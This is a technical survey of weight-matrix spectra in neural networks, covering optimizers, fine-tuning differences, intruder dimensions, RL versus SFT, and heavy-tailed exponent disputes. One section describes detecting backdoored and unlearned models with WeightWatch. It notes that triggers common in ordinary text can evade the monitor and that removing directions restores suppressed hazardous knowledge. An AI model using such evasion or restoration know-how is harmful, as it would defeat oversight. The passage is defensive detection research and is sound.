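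Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, approximately replaces each update with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but equal singular values. In the linear network with patterns of strength 4 and 1, an exact version without momentum would make the singular values for both patterns grow at the same speed. They have to reach 2 and 1 in each matrix, so the weak pattern would be complete in about half the time the strong one takes. Under ordinary gradient descent, the strong pattern is complete first, and the effective rank drops to about 1.24 along the way. With this version of Muon, it would stay close to 2.

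The same calculation suggests that Muon should produce flatter weight spectra than gradient descent, at least early in training, because it takes equally large steps in weak and strong directions, including directions that contain only batch noise. This prediction does not directly apply to a comparison with AdamW, which differs from gradient descent by rescaling each weight's update separately. To measure the difference between Muon and AdamW, one could train the same model from the same starting weights with each optimizer and compare the singular values at checkpoints with equal loss.

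## Before-and-after comparisons of fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is a second, usually much shorter round of training that adapts a trained model to a task or a way of answering. If a developer publishes the weights from before and after, researchers can subtract one matrix from the other to see exactly what fine-tuning changed, without assuming a noise level or independent entries. Some of that change may still be noise from the random choice of training batches.

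### Two ways to compare the matrices

Let W₀ be a weight matrix before fine-tuning, W₁ the same matrix afterwards, and ΔW = W₁ − W₀. One can either decompose ΔW, or decompose W₀ and W₁ separately and compare their singular values and vectors. The two methods can give quite different results.

If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from W₀, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), to W₁, with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0), the singular values remain 3 and 1 and the input directions stay the same, but the two output directions swap. Comparing only the singular values would show no change, although the layer gives a different output for almost every input. The difference W₁ − W₀ has rows (−3, 1) and (3, −1). It has rank one, with singular value √20 ≈ 4.47, input direction (3, −1) and output direction (−1, 1). Neither direction is a singular vector of W₀ or W₁.

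In a real model, ΔW is usually much smaller than W₀, so the singular vectors of W₁ mostly describe the original training. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026), which combines checkpoints from one training run, therefore subtracts the starting weights before computing the SVD. Comparing the vectors of W₁ with those of W₀ is more useful for checking whether an update was strong enough to reorganise the matrix.

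### Intruder dimensions

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that

W₁ = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where r is the largest rank the update can have and α is a constant that sets its strength. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared this with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight freely. They call a singular vector of W₁ an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of W₀ is below a threshold ε. Their main count covers the output directions with the ten largest singular values in each matrix.

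An intruder can lie within the space spanned by the old vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of no more than about 0.06 with any one of 4,096 perpendicular vectors, even though together they span the whole space. An intruder can also be a mixture of old vectors. An equal mixture of five has a similarity of 0.45 with each, so it would count as an intruder at ε = 0.5.

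The models were RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on six classification tasks, LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on code or maths, and LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256 and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. At rank 2,048, LoRA on maths produced none. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9.

Shuttleworth and colleagues linked intruders to forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. When they varied the learning rate and length of training for RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on text like RoBERTa's original training data. For LLaMA2-7B, where they measured forgetting by accuracy on unrelated tasks, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model. These correlations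 could arise simply because training longer or at a higher learning rate increases both intruders and forgetting.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers scaled down the strongest intruder in each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B trained on maths at rank 256, reducing it to 30% of its strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down a neighbouring original direction made forgetting worse. This control is imperfect because weakening an original direction damages something the old model used, whereas weakening an intruder moves the matrix back towards W₀. Undoing an equal amount of the update elsewhere would be a fairer comparison.

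Intruders also can't be the only cause of forgetting. After training on one task, full fine-tuning usually forgot more than LoRA did, despite producing almost no intruders. But when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, LoRA added intruders with each task and lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at low ranks. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) instead attributes forgetting to the angle between the tasks' subspaces. When those subspaces were nearly perpendicular, changing the rank from 1 to 32 had little effect on forgetting.

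### When an update becomes an intruder

Later work found intruders in many more models. *VeFA* (2025) reports them across several language-understanding tasks, and notes that a layer can have few intruders that carry much of the update, or many that carry little. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tried to predict when they appear. They reused Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theory of a signal in noise, with the pretrained matrix in the place of the noise. Let φ(z) be the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the singular values of W₀, and let c be its shorter side divided by its longer side. A new direction should emerge once the largest singular value of the update exceeds

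1 / √(φ(z) · [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z])

with z slightly above σ₁. For a large matrix of pure noise, this gives the same threshold as before. It assumes that the update's directions are unrelated to those of W₀.

The formula was tested on 18 LoRA updates to seven base models, with each update scaled up and down until intruders appeared. Its prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Assigning every matrix the median threshold measured for its own update scored 83%, but the formula needs only the pretrained weights and the size of the update. Using σ₁ as the threshold scored 71%, though it ranked the matrices slightly better than the formula did (a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.66). Intruders are common after LoRA but not inevitable. At rank 256 and normal strength, the share of matrices with intruders ranged from none in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral.

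Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B again produced almost no intruders. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to full fine-tuning spreading an update over roughly 350 to 400 directions. But spreading alone can't explain why the largest piece was only 0.5% to 0.8% of the threshold. An update spread over 385 directions has a total size of at most about 20 (√385) times its largest piece, so even if it were concentrated in one direction, it would reach only about a tenth of the threshold. The full updates were probably also much smaller, unless a large part lay along the leading pretrained directions, which the measurement left out.

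The study also compares updates of equal size, which the original work did not do. In Mistral at twice the normal update strength, applying only the part of the update in matrices predicted to be above their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. An update of equal size in the other matrices raised it to 39. In Qwen at four times the normal strength, the increases were much closer, at 4.20 and 2.69. The choice of matrices can therefore matter a great deal, but mostly when the update is already too strong. In normal training, capping each matrix's update according to its threshold cut Mistral's increase in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77. Reducing all the updates by the same factor did about as well, and halving the learning rate cut the increase further, to 1.12.

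### Monitoring activations along the difference

The SVD of ΔW can be used more directly to find what fine-tuning taught a model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decompose the differences in each layer's attention-output and MLP output matrices and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each. While the model processes ordinary conversations, their method, WeightWatch, records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. It then flags any input that produces a similarity outside a direction's range and widens that range to include the new value.

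False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. Among n ordinary inputs in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of being the highest on a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower because the same input often triggers alarms on several directions.

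Some of the test models contained backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears. Others had undergone "unlearning", which trains a model to suppress a topic. The table shows the share of relevant inputs that WeightWatch flagged by the end of the model's reply, and its false-positive rate on ordinary conversations.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged | False positives |
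|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter unlearned | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Harmful content unlearned | 95.4% | 0.90% |
| Hazardous biology and cyber knowledge unlearned | 36.2% | 0.74% |

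These are good results for a method that needs no examples of the trigger. The paper's summary of 93% to 100% for backdoors leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. The method did much better on other trigger words. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means the method may miss a trigger that has already widened the range.

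The directions also affect behaviour. Removing them from the activations of the model trained to unlearn biology knowledge restored 77% of its original score on a test of hazardous biology. This links the directions to the suppression of that knowledge and shows that the knowledge was still in the weights.

To examine released models, the researchers ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model then described what the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations for each direction had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The model with the most emoji directions therefore also used emoji most often, but the order of the other two was reversed. Only Qwen had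 directions about Chinese political content, and all three had some about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, which allowed a further check of the labels. The data do contain Midjourney prompts, but about 2% to 4% of the examples were political, and no direction was labelled as political. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a topic was absent from training. There is also no baseline showing what labels random directions would get.

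These comparisons require the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) found that even with the base model, weight-difference methods can miss changes that comparing activations detects.

### Reinforcement learning away from the principal directions

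Developers often fine-tune in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards the model's own answers. In maths and programming, software can check those answers automatically. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that RL with automatic checking avoids a weight matrix's principal directions, those with the largest singular values, while SFT targets them.

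They measured rotation by comparing the spaces spanned by the k leading singular vectors before and after training. If the columns of U₀ and U₁ are those vectors, the singular values of U₀ᵀU₁ are the cosines of the angles between the two spaces. Comparing whole spaces avoids counting it as rotation when vectors with close singular values swap or mix within the leading k. They also measured spectral drift, which is the norm of the change in the vector of singular values divided by the norm of the original vector. In Qwen3-8B, RL caused little rotation or drift, and SFT caused much more of both. Models trained with RL to use tools or to match human preferences also showed little change.

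Zhu and colleagues also tested individual weights. They kept only the leading singular components of each matrix and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed these less often than chance would predict. However, rounding could produce much of this pattern, because the models store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds larger weights more coarsely. A weight of 0.1 has to change by about 0.00024 for its stored value to change, but a weight of 0.001 has to change by only about 0.000004. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would hide many changes to them. Zhu and colleagues treat rounding as amplifying the pattern, not causing it.

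Their explanation has three parts. Each RL step changes the model's output distribution only slightly, which limits the size of the weight update. The pretrained weights then steer the update towards directions in which the loss has low curvature, and rounding hides the smallest changes. The theorems support the first part better than the second. They show that a small ΔW can change each singular value only a little, and can rotate the leading singular subspace only a little if the spectrum has a large gap below it. These bounds hold for any small update, including one along the principal directions.

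To test the role of the pretrained weights, the researchers rotated or reordered parts of some layers without changing the model's function. The positions of the updated weights then matched those of an ordinary run no better than chance. But rotating a matrix moves its entries, so the match would disappear even if RL still changed the same directions relative to the singular vectors. In a more convincing experiment, updating only the principal half of the weights during training gave the worst results, while updating the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, reached accuracy similar to normal RL's.

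### Whether the training method makes the difference

Update size could explain much of why SFT rotates the singular vectors more than RL does. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average update length of about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT. An update more than 200 times as large should rotate the singular vectors more, whichever method produced it.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, found no clear division between SFT and RL in 12 sequences of fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the singular values before and after training was above 0.9999 at every stage, including SFT. This measure is unaffected by uniform rescaling, which *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports as the main effect of fine-tuning on singular values. Small changes in the relative sizes of the singular values also barely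 affect it, so SFT may still have caused more drift than RL. But in a pair of runs with controlled data and compute, Qi and colleagues describe the SFT and RL updates as nearly identical in size and direction. If that holds for other models, the difference that Zhu and colleagues found comes more from how developers usually run the two methods than from the methods themselves.

The models' behaviour had changed considerably while their spectra had not. To find out which part of an update mattered, Qi and colleagues wrote it in the coordinates of the original singular vectors:

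P = U₀ᵀΔWV₀

A diagonal entry of P strengthens or weakens an original piece, and an off-diagonal entry connects an original input direction to a different output direction. For a rectangular matrix, part of the update can also lie outside these coordinates. The researchers removed the diagonal part of the update and tested the models on five maths benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where fine-tuning had improved the average score by at least one point, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the full update.

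This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the diagonal part usually held at most about 1% of the update's squared size, and removing a random part of the same size did equally little harm. The comparison was informative in two sequences. In one, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. The other involved a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and removing the diagonal part lowered its score by 20.3 points. After the removal, the model kept reconsidering its answers, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46.

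Removing the diagonal also differs from restoring the old singular values. In the 2 by 2 example, the singular values are the same before and after, yet the diagonal of P contains −3 and −1. The two operations give nearly the same result when the update is small and the singular values are well separated. *ISO* (2026) tests the idea differently, by holding the singular values fixed and training only the input and output directions. Its variants matched the accuracy of ordinary RL in fewer updates on reasoning and coding tasks, so RL can add abilities without changing the singular values.

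Researchers disagree about where the useful part of an RL update lies. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) proposes that it lies within the base model's spectral subspace. This conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' account if that subspace consists of the leading directions. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that the largest singular component of ΔW accounts for most of the gain in reasoning, although it holds less of the update than the other components combined. The paper takes the steady decline of the remaining singular values as evidence that they are not random, but the singular values of a pure noise matrix also decline steadily.

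## Measuring the tail: exponents, fits and disputes

The signal-plus-noise model divides a spectrum into a bulk and a few outliers. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018, journal version 2021), Martin and Mahoney argued that this division fails in large, well-trained networks, where the large singular values fall off so gradually that no edge separates them from the bulk. Martin and Mahoney call this account heavy-tailed self-regularization (HTSR), because they think training itself restrains the network as an explicit penalty on the weights would.

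The squared singular values of the first dense layer in LeNet5, a small digit recogniser from the 1990s, follow the Marchenko–Pastur law up to about 3.5, with a few outliers reaching almost 25. The values for the first dense layer of AlexNet, another image classifier, cover a similar range, up to about 30, but the bulk has no visible edge and thins out into the tail.

Martin and Mahoney describe such a tail with a power law. The density of squared singular values λ in the tail is proportional to λ^(−α), and the number of them above a threshold x is proportional to x^(−(α−1)). Doubling the threshold leaves half of the values if α is 2, a quarter if α is 3 and an eighth if α is 4. These fractions don't depend on the starting threshold, so a pure power law has no natural cutoff between signal and noise. Some authors fit the singular values instead of their squares, which changes the exponent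 from α to 2α − 1.

### The phases and the batch-size experiment

Martin and Mahoney sort spectra into five main phases and a sixth, pathological one, and call the scheme "5+1". They demonstrated the phases in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, changing only the batch size. The table gives their results for the first dense layer, a 4,096 by 384 matrix.

| Phase | Squared singular values | Batch size |
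|---|---|---|
| Random-like | fit the Marchenko–Pastur law | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | a few lie at or just beyond the edge | 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | a few lie well beyond a sharp edge | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | many lie beyond the edge, which blurs | below 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | no Marchenko–Pastur curve fits | 2 |
| Rank collapse | many are zero | not reached by batch size |

They track the sequence with one number, the MP soft rank, which is the square of the bulk edge divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is 1 for pure noise and falls towards 0 as the tail grows. For the earlier example, with an edge at 1.92 and an outlier at 2.14, it is (1.92/2.14)², or 0.80. Both the soft rank and the stable rank fell as the batches became smaller, while accuracy on new images generally rose.

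In their abstract, Martin and Mahoney attribute all six phases to batch size, but they produced rank collapse with an extreme penalty on the weights. The second dense layer showed only four of the main phases. Martin and Mahoney assigned the phases by looking at histograms. Their evidence for the heavy-tailed phase at batch size 2 is a change in curvature and a bulk that almost touches the outliers.

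Changing the batch size also changes the number of weight updates, so it doesn't isolate the cause either. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through them takes 25,000 updates at batch size 2 and 100 at batch size 500. The learning rate was the same throughout, so the small-batch networks had many more opportunities to move their weights. The networks with the largest batches also fitted their training images less well, and their spectra may look random partly because they had learned less. The experiment does show that the same architecture trained on the same dataset can produce very different spectra.

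### Estimating the exponent

A straight line through a histogram on logarithmic axes is an unreliable way to estimate α, because the line depends on the bins and the last few bins hold few values. The standard alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For n values above a cutoff c,

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/c)

If the squared singular values above a cutoff of 4 are 16, 9, 6 and 5, the logarithms of their ratios to the cutoff are 1.386, 0.811, 0.405 and 0.223. They add up to 2.826, so α is 1 + 4/2.826, or about 2.42. Raising the cutoff to 5 leaves three values above it, so the logarithms sum to 1.933 and α is about 2.55.

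The second calculation is the Hill formula, which puts the cutoff at one of the observed values and counts only the larger ones as the tail. Some software also counts the value at the cutoff, which changes n from 3 to 4 and α from 2.55 to 3.07. With hundreds of values, this difference nearly disappears.

The choice of cutoff matters more. Martin and Mahoney use a rule proposed by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. Each observed value is used in turn as the cutoff, α is fitted, and the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions is measured. The rule selects the cutoff with the smallest gap. It always returns an exponent, even for a spectrum with no power-law tail.

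The estimate of α is noisy when few values lie above the cutoff. For n independent values above it, the standard error is about (α − 1)/√n. If 16 of the 64 nonzero singular values of a GPT-2 medium OV matrix lie above the cutoff and α is 3, the standard error is 0.5, so estimates of 2.5 and 3.5 would both be unsurprising. The estimate of α − 1 is also too high by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average, and choosing the cutoff from the same data adds uncertainty. Martin and Mahoney left out LeNet5's last layer, which has only ten values.

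The usual reading of α comes from Martin and his collaborators, whose WeightWatcher software reports it for each layer. They consider values between 2 and about 6 healthy. They read higher values as a sign of too little learning and values below 2 as a possible sign of overfitting. The healthy range resembles the results of Martin and Mahoney's 2018 survey of published image and language models, in which more than 80% of layers had exponents between 2 and 4 and nearly all the rest were below 6.

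Exponents near either end of the "healthy" range should be interpreted cautiously. Martin and Mahoney tested the fitting method on artificial matrices and judged it reliable only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5, which excludes much of that range. At the lower end, three of the VGG image classifiers in the survey each have a layer with an exponent between 1.95 and 1.98. These were standard published models, and exponents so close to 2 could fall on either side of it by chance.

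### Is the tail a power law?

Thamm and colleagues tested the power-law description, first with Hill plots, which show how the estimated exponent α changes along the spectrum. Their version averages the local slope of the cumulative distribution over 20 neighbouring values. A true power law would give a long flat stretch, and they found none in three of the four spectra they plotted. The fourth, from a layer of VGG19, had a flat stretch at an α of about 2, but α rose to about 3 among the largest singular values, so a single exponent does not describe that tail.

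The second test estimates how often data drawn from a true power law would fit as badly as the real data did. Thamm and colleagues generated 2,500 artificial samples from each fitted power law, refitted them, and compared the gaps between samples and fits with the gap for the real data. They also compared the power law with a truncated one, λ^(−α)e^(−bλ), whose exponential factor makes the tail fall faster at the far end. They rejected the power law if the p-value was below 0.05 or the truncated version fitted significantly better.

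| Layer | α | p-value | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first dense | 2.29 | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet, second dense | 2.25 | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet, third dense | 3.02 | 0.999 | not rejected |
| VGG19, first dense | 2.27 | 0.0011 | rejected |
| VGG19, second dense | 2.19 | 0.0007 | rejected |
| VGG19, third dense | 2.07 | 0.059 | rejected in favour of truncation |
| Small fully connected network | 2.51 | 0.0019 | rejected |
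| Small convolutional network | 2.14 | 0.963 | not rejected |

Thamm and colleagues' exponents for AlexNet and VGG19 match Martin and Mahoney's to two decimal places, but the two groups disagree about what the exponents describe. Thamm and colleagues accept α only as a heuristic for comparing spectra.

Part of the disagreement arises because the groups asked different questions. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with exponential, stretched exponential, log-normal and truncated power-law alternatives, and either the power law or its truncated form always fit best. Fitting better than the alternatives doesn't mean that the fit is good. The truncated form fit better than the plain power law in 10 of the 32 image-model layers they list, all 10 in VGG networks.

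A power law can be a reasonable summary of a spectrum even when a test rejects it. The largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions was 5.3 percentage points in AlexNet's first dense layer and 3.7 in its second. With enough data, a test will detect such modest gaps. However, the test assumes independent values, and singular values that repel each other are spaced more evenly than independent draws. A true power-law spectrum would then show smaller gaps than independent draws from the same power law. This probably makes the rejections more reliable and the two very high p-values weaker evidence for a power law.

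Mahoney's later work moves towards the truncated description. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, note that truncated power laws can describe weight spectra more informatively, and their theory predicts them. This gives up the claim that the tails are pure power laws but keeps the broader claim that they are heavy, which Thamm and colleagues also accept. Describing a truncated tail takes two numbers, the exponent α and the cutoff, so layers with the same α can have quite different largest singular values.

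### The effect of matrix shape

The exponent also depends on the proportions of the matrix. For large matrices of independent random numbers, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the α that a fit would return. The table shows these values with the cutoff at the median, so that the fit uses the larger half of the squared singular values.

| Rows to columns | α for pure noise (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.1 |
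| 4 to 1 | 3.5 |
| 16 to 1 | 5.9 |

These matrices are untrained and have no power-law tails, yet all three exponents fall in the "healthy" range. The exponent rises with the aspect ratio because the noise edges move closer together, and a narrower spectrum looks like a steeper tail. The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman rule would give different cutoffs and exponents, but any difference between a square attention matrix and a 4-to-1 MLP matrix may still come from their shapes rather than their training.

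*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) proposes a correction called FARMS. It takes sub-matrices of one fixed aspect ratio from each layer, combines their spectra, and estimates that layer's exponent from the result. Any sub-matrix of a matrix of independent random numbers also has independent random entries, so purely random layers of any shape share the same baseline. The paper reports better results when the corrected exponents guide learning rates and pruning.

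Cutting a matrix into blocks also weakens the learned signal in each block. Suppose the 4,096 by 1,024 noise matrix from the earlier example contains a signal of strength 1.2. This is above the threshold of 0.905, so the signal produces an outlier. If the signal is spread evenly over the rows, each of four 1,024 by 1,024 blocks contains a signal of strength 0.6, which is below the block threshold of 0.64, and the outlier disappears from all four spectra. The corrected exponent is therefore easier to compare between layers but less sensitive to weak, widely spread signals.

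### Heavy-tailed entries or correlated ones

A few very large weights can produce a heavy-tailed spectrum on their own. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has one nonzero singular value, equal to the absolute value of that entry. In a matrix of independent entries with a sufficiently heavy tail, the largest singular values are close to the absolute values of the largest entries. If the entries have a density proportional to x^(−1−μ) with μ below 4, the squared singular values have a tail exponent of 1 + μ/2.

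Martin and Mahoney compare trained spectra with those of random matrices that have heavy-tailed entries. For example, the spectrum of AlexNet's last layer resembles that of a random matrix of the same shape with μ = 2.5. They use these random matrices only as a stand-in for matrices with strong correlations, and do not claim that the individual trained weights are heavy-tailed. According to Hodgkinson and colleagues, measurements of modern networks show heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries.

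Randomly shuffling a matrix's entries distinguishes between the two explanations, because it keeps every weight but destroys the correlations between them. A heavy tail that comes from the entries themselves would remain. When Martin and Mahoney shuffled a trained layer of their small convolutional network, the outliers disappeared and the spectrum fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Gradient noise may be a source of heavy-tailed entries. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) studies noise that scales with the weights instead of simply adding to them. For example, a number might double with probability one fifth and otherwise halve, with a small constant added each time. It usually stays small, but a series of doublings occasionally makes it huge. Over many steps, values twice as large are about a quarter as common. The paper shows that optimisation can generate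 such tails in the weights, but leaves the proof for spectra to future work. Trained weights usually lack heavy-tailed entries, so this mechanism alone doesn't explain the observed spectra.

Correlations between entries can produce a heavy-tailed spectrum even when no individual entry is heavy-tailed. For example, multiplying a Gaussian random matrix by a fixed matrix with a power-law spectrum gives a product with Gaussian entries but a heavy-tailed spectrum. In a network, the fixed matrix could represent the data, because the covariances of large datasets often have power-law spectra. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept that data matter, but point out that if data alone determined the exponent, different architectures trained on the same data would have similar exponents, and they don't. In Martin and Mahoney's survey, for instance, the last layers of VGG19 and its batch-normalised version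 have exponents of 2.07 and 3.03, even though they have the same shape and were trained on the same images.

### From outliers to a tail

Training can also create a heavy tail without any gradient noise. In *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, later published as *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks to imitate a simple function, the "teacher". They used all the examples at every step, so the choice of batches added no randomness. Large early steps produced an outlier along a direction related to the teacher. With further large steps, this outlier interacted with the bulk and the spectrum became heavy-tailed.

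In the batch-size experiment, smaller batches bring more updates as well as more noise, and Kothapalli and colleagues' result shows that updates alone can produce a heavy tail. Their result doesn't rule out a role for noise in ordinary training, and it comes from very small networks early in training.

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the first stage, in which the teacher's contributions accumulate over many updates and push outliers out of a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. The second stage, from outliers to a tail, seems to depend strongly on the optimizer. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), the same student network ended with an almost unchanged spectrum under gradient descent, one outlier under stochastic gradient descent with a larger learning rate, and a heavy tail under Adam, a close relative of AdamW.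 The heavy-tailed network generalised best. After training, the space spanned by its 100 leading singular vectors was aligned with the teacher's directions, so the tail contained something the network had learned. But the three runs differed in learning rate as well as optimizer, so it is hard to tell which produced the tail.

*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) studies how many training steps the second stage takes. It counts the steps until a run first passes a test for a heavy tail, and treats a run that ends before then as an incomplete observation, since a tail might have formed with more training. The paper also notes that the final exponent α does not show when the tail formed. One run might develop a heavy tail at step 5 and another at step 190, and both could end with about the same α.

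### A model with weaker repulsion

Hodgkinson and colleagues do not follow training step by step. They ask what kind of matrix training is likely to end with, and treat the optimizer as a compromise between reducing the loss and staying close to the random starting distribution. For a distribution q over the network's parameters, it minimises

average loss under q + τ × KL(q ‖ starting distribution)

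At a high temperature τ, the parameters stay close to random, while at a low τ the optimizer can concentrate on those with the lowest loss. The network's features, its internal representations of the inputs, have a separate temperature, so they can learn at a different rate from the final layer.

The resulting spectrum follows the "high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur" distribution, which adds to the ordinary law a parameter κ that controls how strongly the eigenvalues repel one another. In an ordinary random matrix, strong repulsion keeps the eigenvalues in a compact bulk. As κ falls, they can spread into a heavy tail, even if the matrix entries are not heavy-tailed. "High temperature" refers to the eigenvalues, which behave like particles in a gas so hot that their mutual repulsion has little effect. Lowering the training temperature, by contrast, makes the tail heavier.

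Hodgkinson and colleagues identify three independent causes of heavy tails:

- complex correlations in the data;
- a lower temperature during training;
- lower eigenvector entropy, meaning that the structure of the network leaves the eigenvectors fewer directions to point in.

The random diagonal matrices mentioned earlier, whose values do not repel each other, are an extreme case of the third cause, because their eigenvectors can only point along the coordinate axes.

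For weight matrices, the model predicts a power law with an exponential cut-off, which agrees with the better fits in the VGG layers. It also explains why networks trained on the same data can have different exponents. But these agreements are broad, and adjusting κ lets the model fit many spectra. The gaps between neighbouring singular values are a more demanding test, because weak repulsion should make small gaps common. In the dense layers of AlexNet and VGG19, Thamm and colleagues found only the ordinary strong repulsion of the Wigner surmise. The model may therefore capture the overall shape of these spectra without describing how their singular values interact. Estimating κ separately from the tail and from the gaps of the same matrix would show how far the two estimates disagree.

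## Correlational tests: does the tail predict model quality?

The exponent α would be useful if it predicted which of two models was better, whatever causes heavy tails. People who download a model have its weights, but often have neither its training data nor a suitable test set. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) computed α and several related metrics for hundreds of published vision and language models and compared them with the models' reported accuracy. HTSR predicts that better models have a smaller α.

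### Metrics that combine α with size

Let λ₁ be the largest squared singular value of a layer. Martin and colleagues concentrate on four metrics, each averaged over a network's layers:

- the log Frobenius norm, log Σλᵢ;
- the log spectral norm, log λ₁;
- weighted alpha, α log λ₁;
- the log α-norm, log Σλᵢ^α.

The two norms measure only the size of the weights, while α measures only the shape of the tail, so it stays the same if every weight doubles. The last two metrics depend on both size and shape, and they are nearly equal when one singular value dominates.

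Weighted alpha can be hard to interpret. With base-10 logarithms, a layer with α = 3 and λ₁ = 100 scores 6, and a layer with α = 2.5 and λ₁ = 1,000 scores 7.5. The second layer has the heavier tail but the worse score. If λ₁ is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a larger α improves the score.

The metric can also change when the network's behaviour does not. In a network with ReLU, a common nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 does not affect the output. If the two layers have exponents of 2 and 4, this rescaling lowers their average weighted alpha by 2 but does not change their exponents or their average log spectral norm.

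### Published vision models

The table shows how well a straight-line fit on each metric explained differences in accuracy within four series of image classifiers. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha | α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
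| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Weighted alpha did best in two series, including the largest, but the spectral norm did best in the other two without needing a power-law fit. All four metrics ranked the ResNets and the DenseNets perfectly. The result is less impressive for the five ResNets, because their accuracy rises with depth, so counting layers would also rank them perfectly.

Plain α is not in the table. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that its average is worse at predicting trends within a series of good models. They recommend it instead for separating well-trained models from poorly trained ones, such as those trained on too little data, because the norms can be misleading in that comparison.

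Other properties of the weights also predict accuracy, so a high correlation doesn't show that the tail itself matters. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) tests simple statistics of the weights, rather than tail exponents, on a collection of 120,000 convolutional networks trained on four datasets. Predictors based on these statistics ranked the networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98. However, the predictors were trained on networks of known accuracy, whereas α can be computed without such examples.

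### Simpson's paradox in the contest models

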